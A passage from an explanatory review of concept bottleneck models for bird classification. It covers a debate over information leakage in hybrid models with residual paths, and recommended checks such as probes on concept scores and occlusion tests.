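In reply to concerns about interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model without leakage also cannot fully explain its predictions if the concept list is incomplete. This argument seems to confuse the prediction with the true label. If a label predictor receives only the displayed scores, those scores fully explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. In the hybrid model, two birds with identical concept scores can get different labels, and the user cannot see why. His stronger argument is that a partial explanation of an accurate model may be more useful than a complete explanation of an inaccurate one.

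Researchers agree more on what to build than this dispute suggests. Almudévar and colleagues want strict limits on the named scores, but for future work they propose an extra component to hold useful information from outside the concepts, which would be close to a benign residual. Galliamov and colleagues are more sceptical of such routes, because concept training cannot control what passes through them.

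Saralajew and colleagues want developers to find out where extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. They recommend reporting the model's accuracy, the accuracy of a probe on its concept scores, the species information in any hidden vectors, and the accuracy that the true annotations allow. Where part annotations exist, they also recommend a localisation or occlusion test. For the hybrid model, a probe on the 22 concept scores would show how much of its accuracy those scores can support. An occlusion test with suitable controls could then help to show whether the scores depend on the parts of the bird that they describe.
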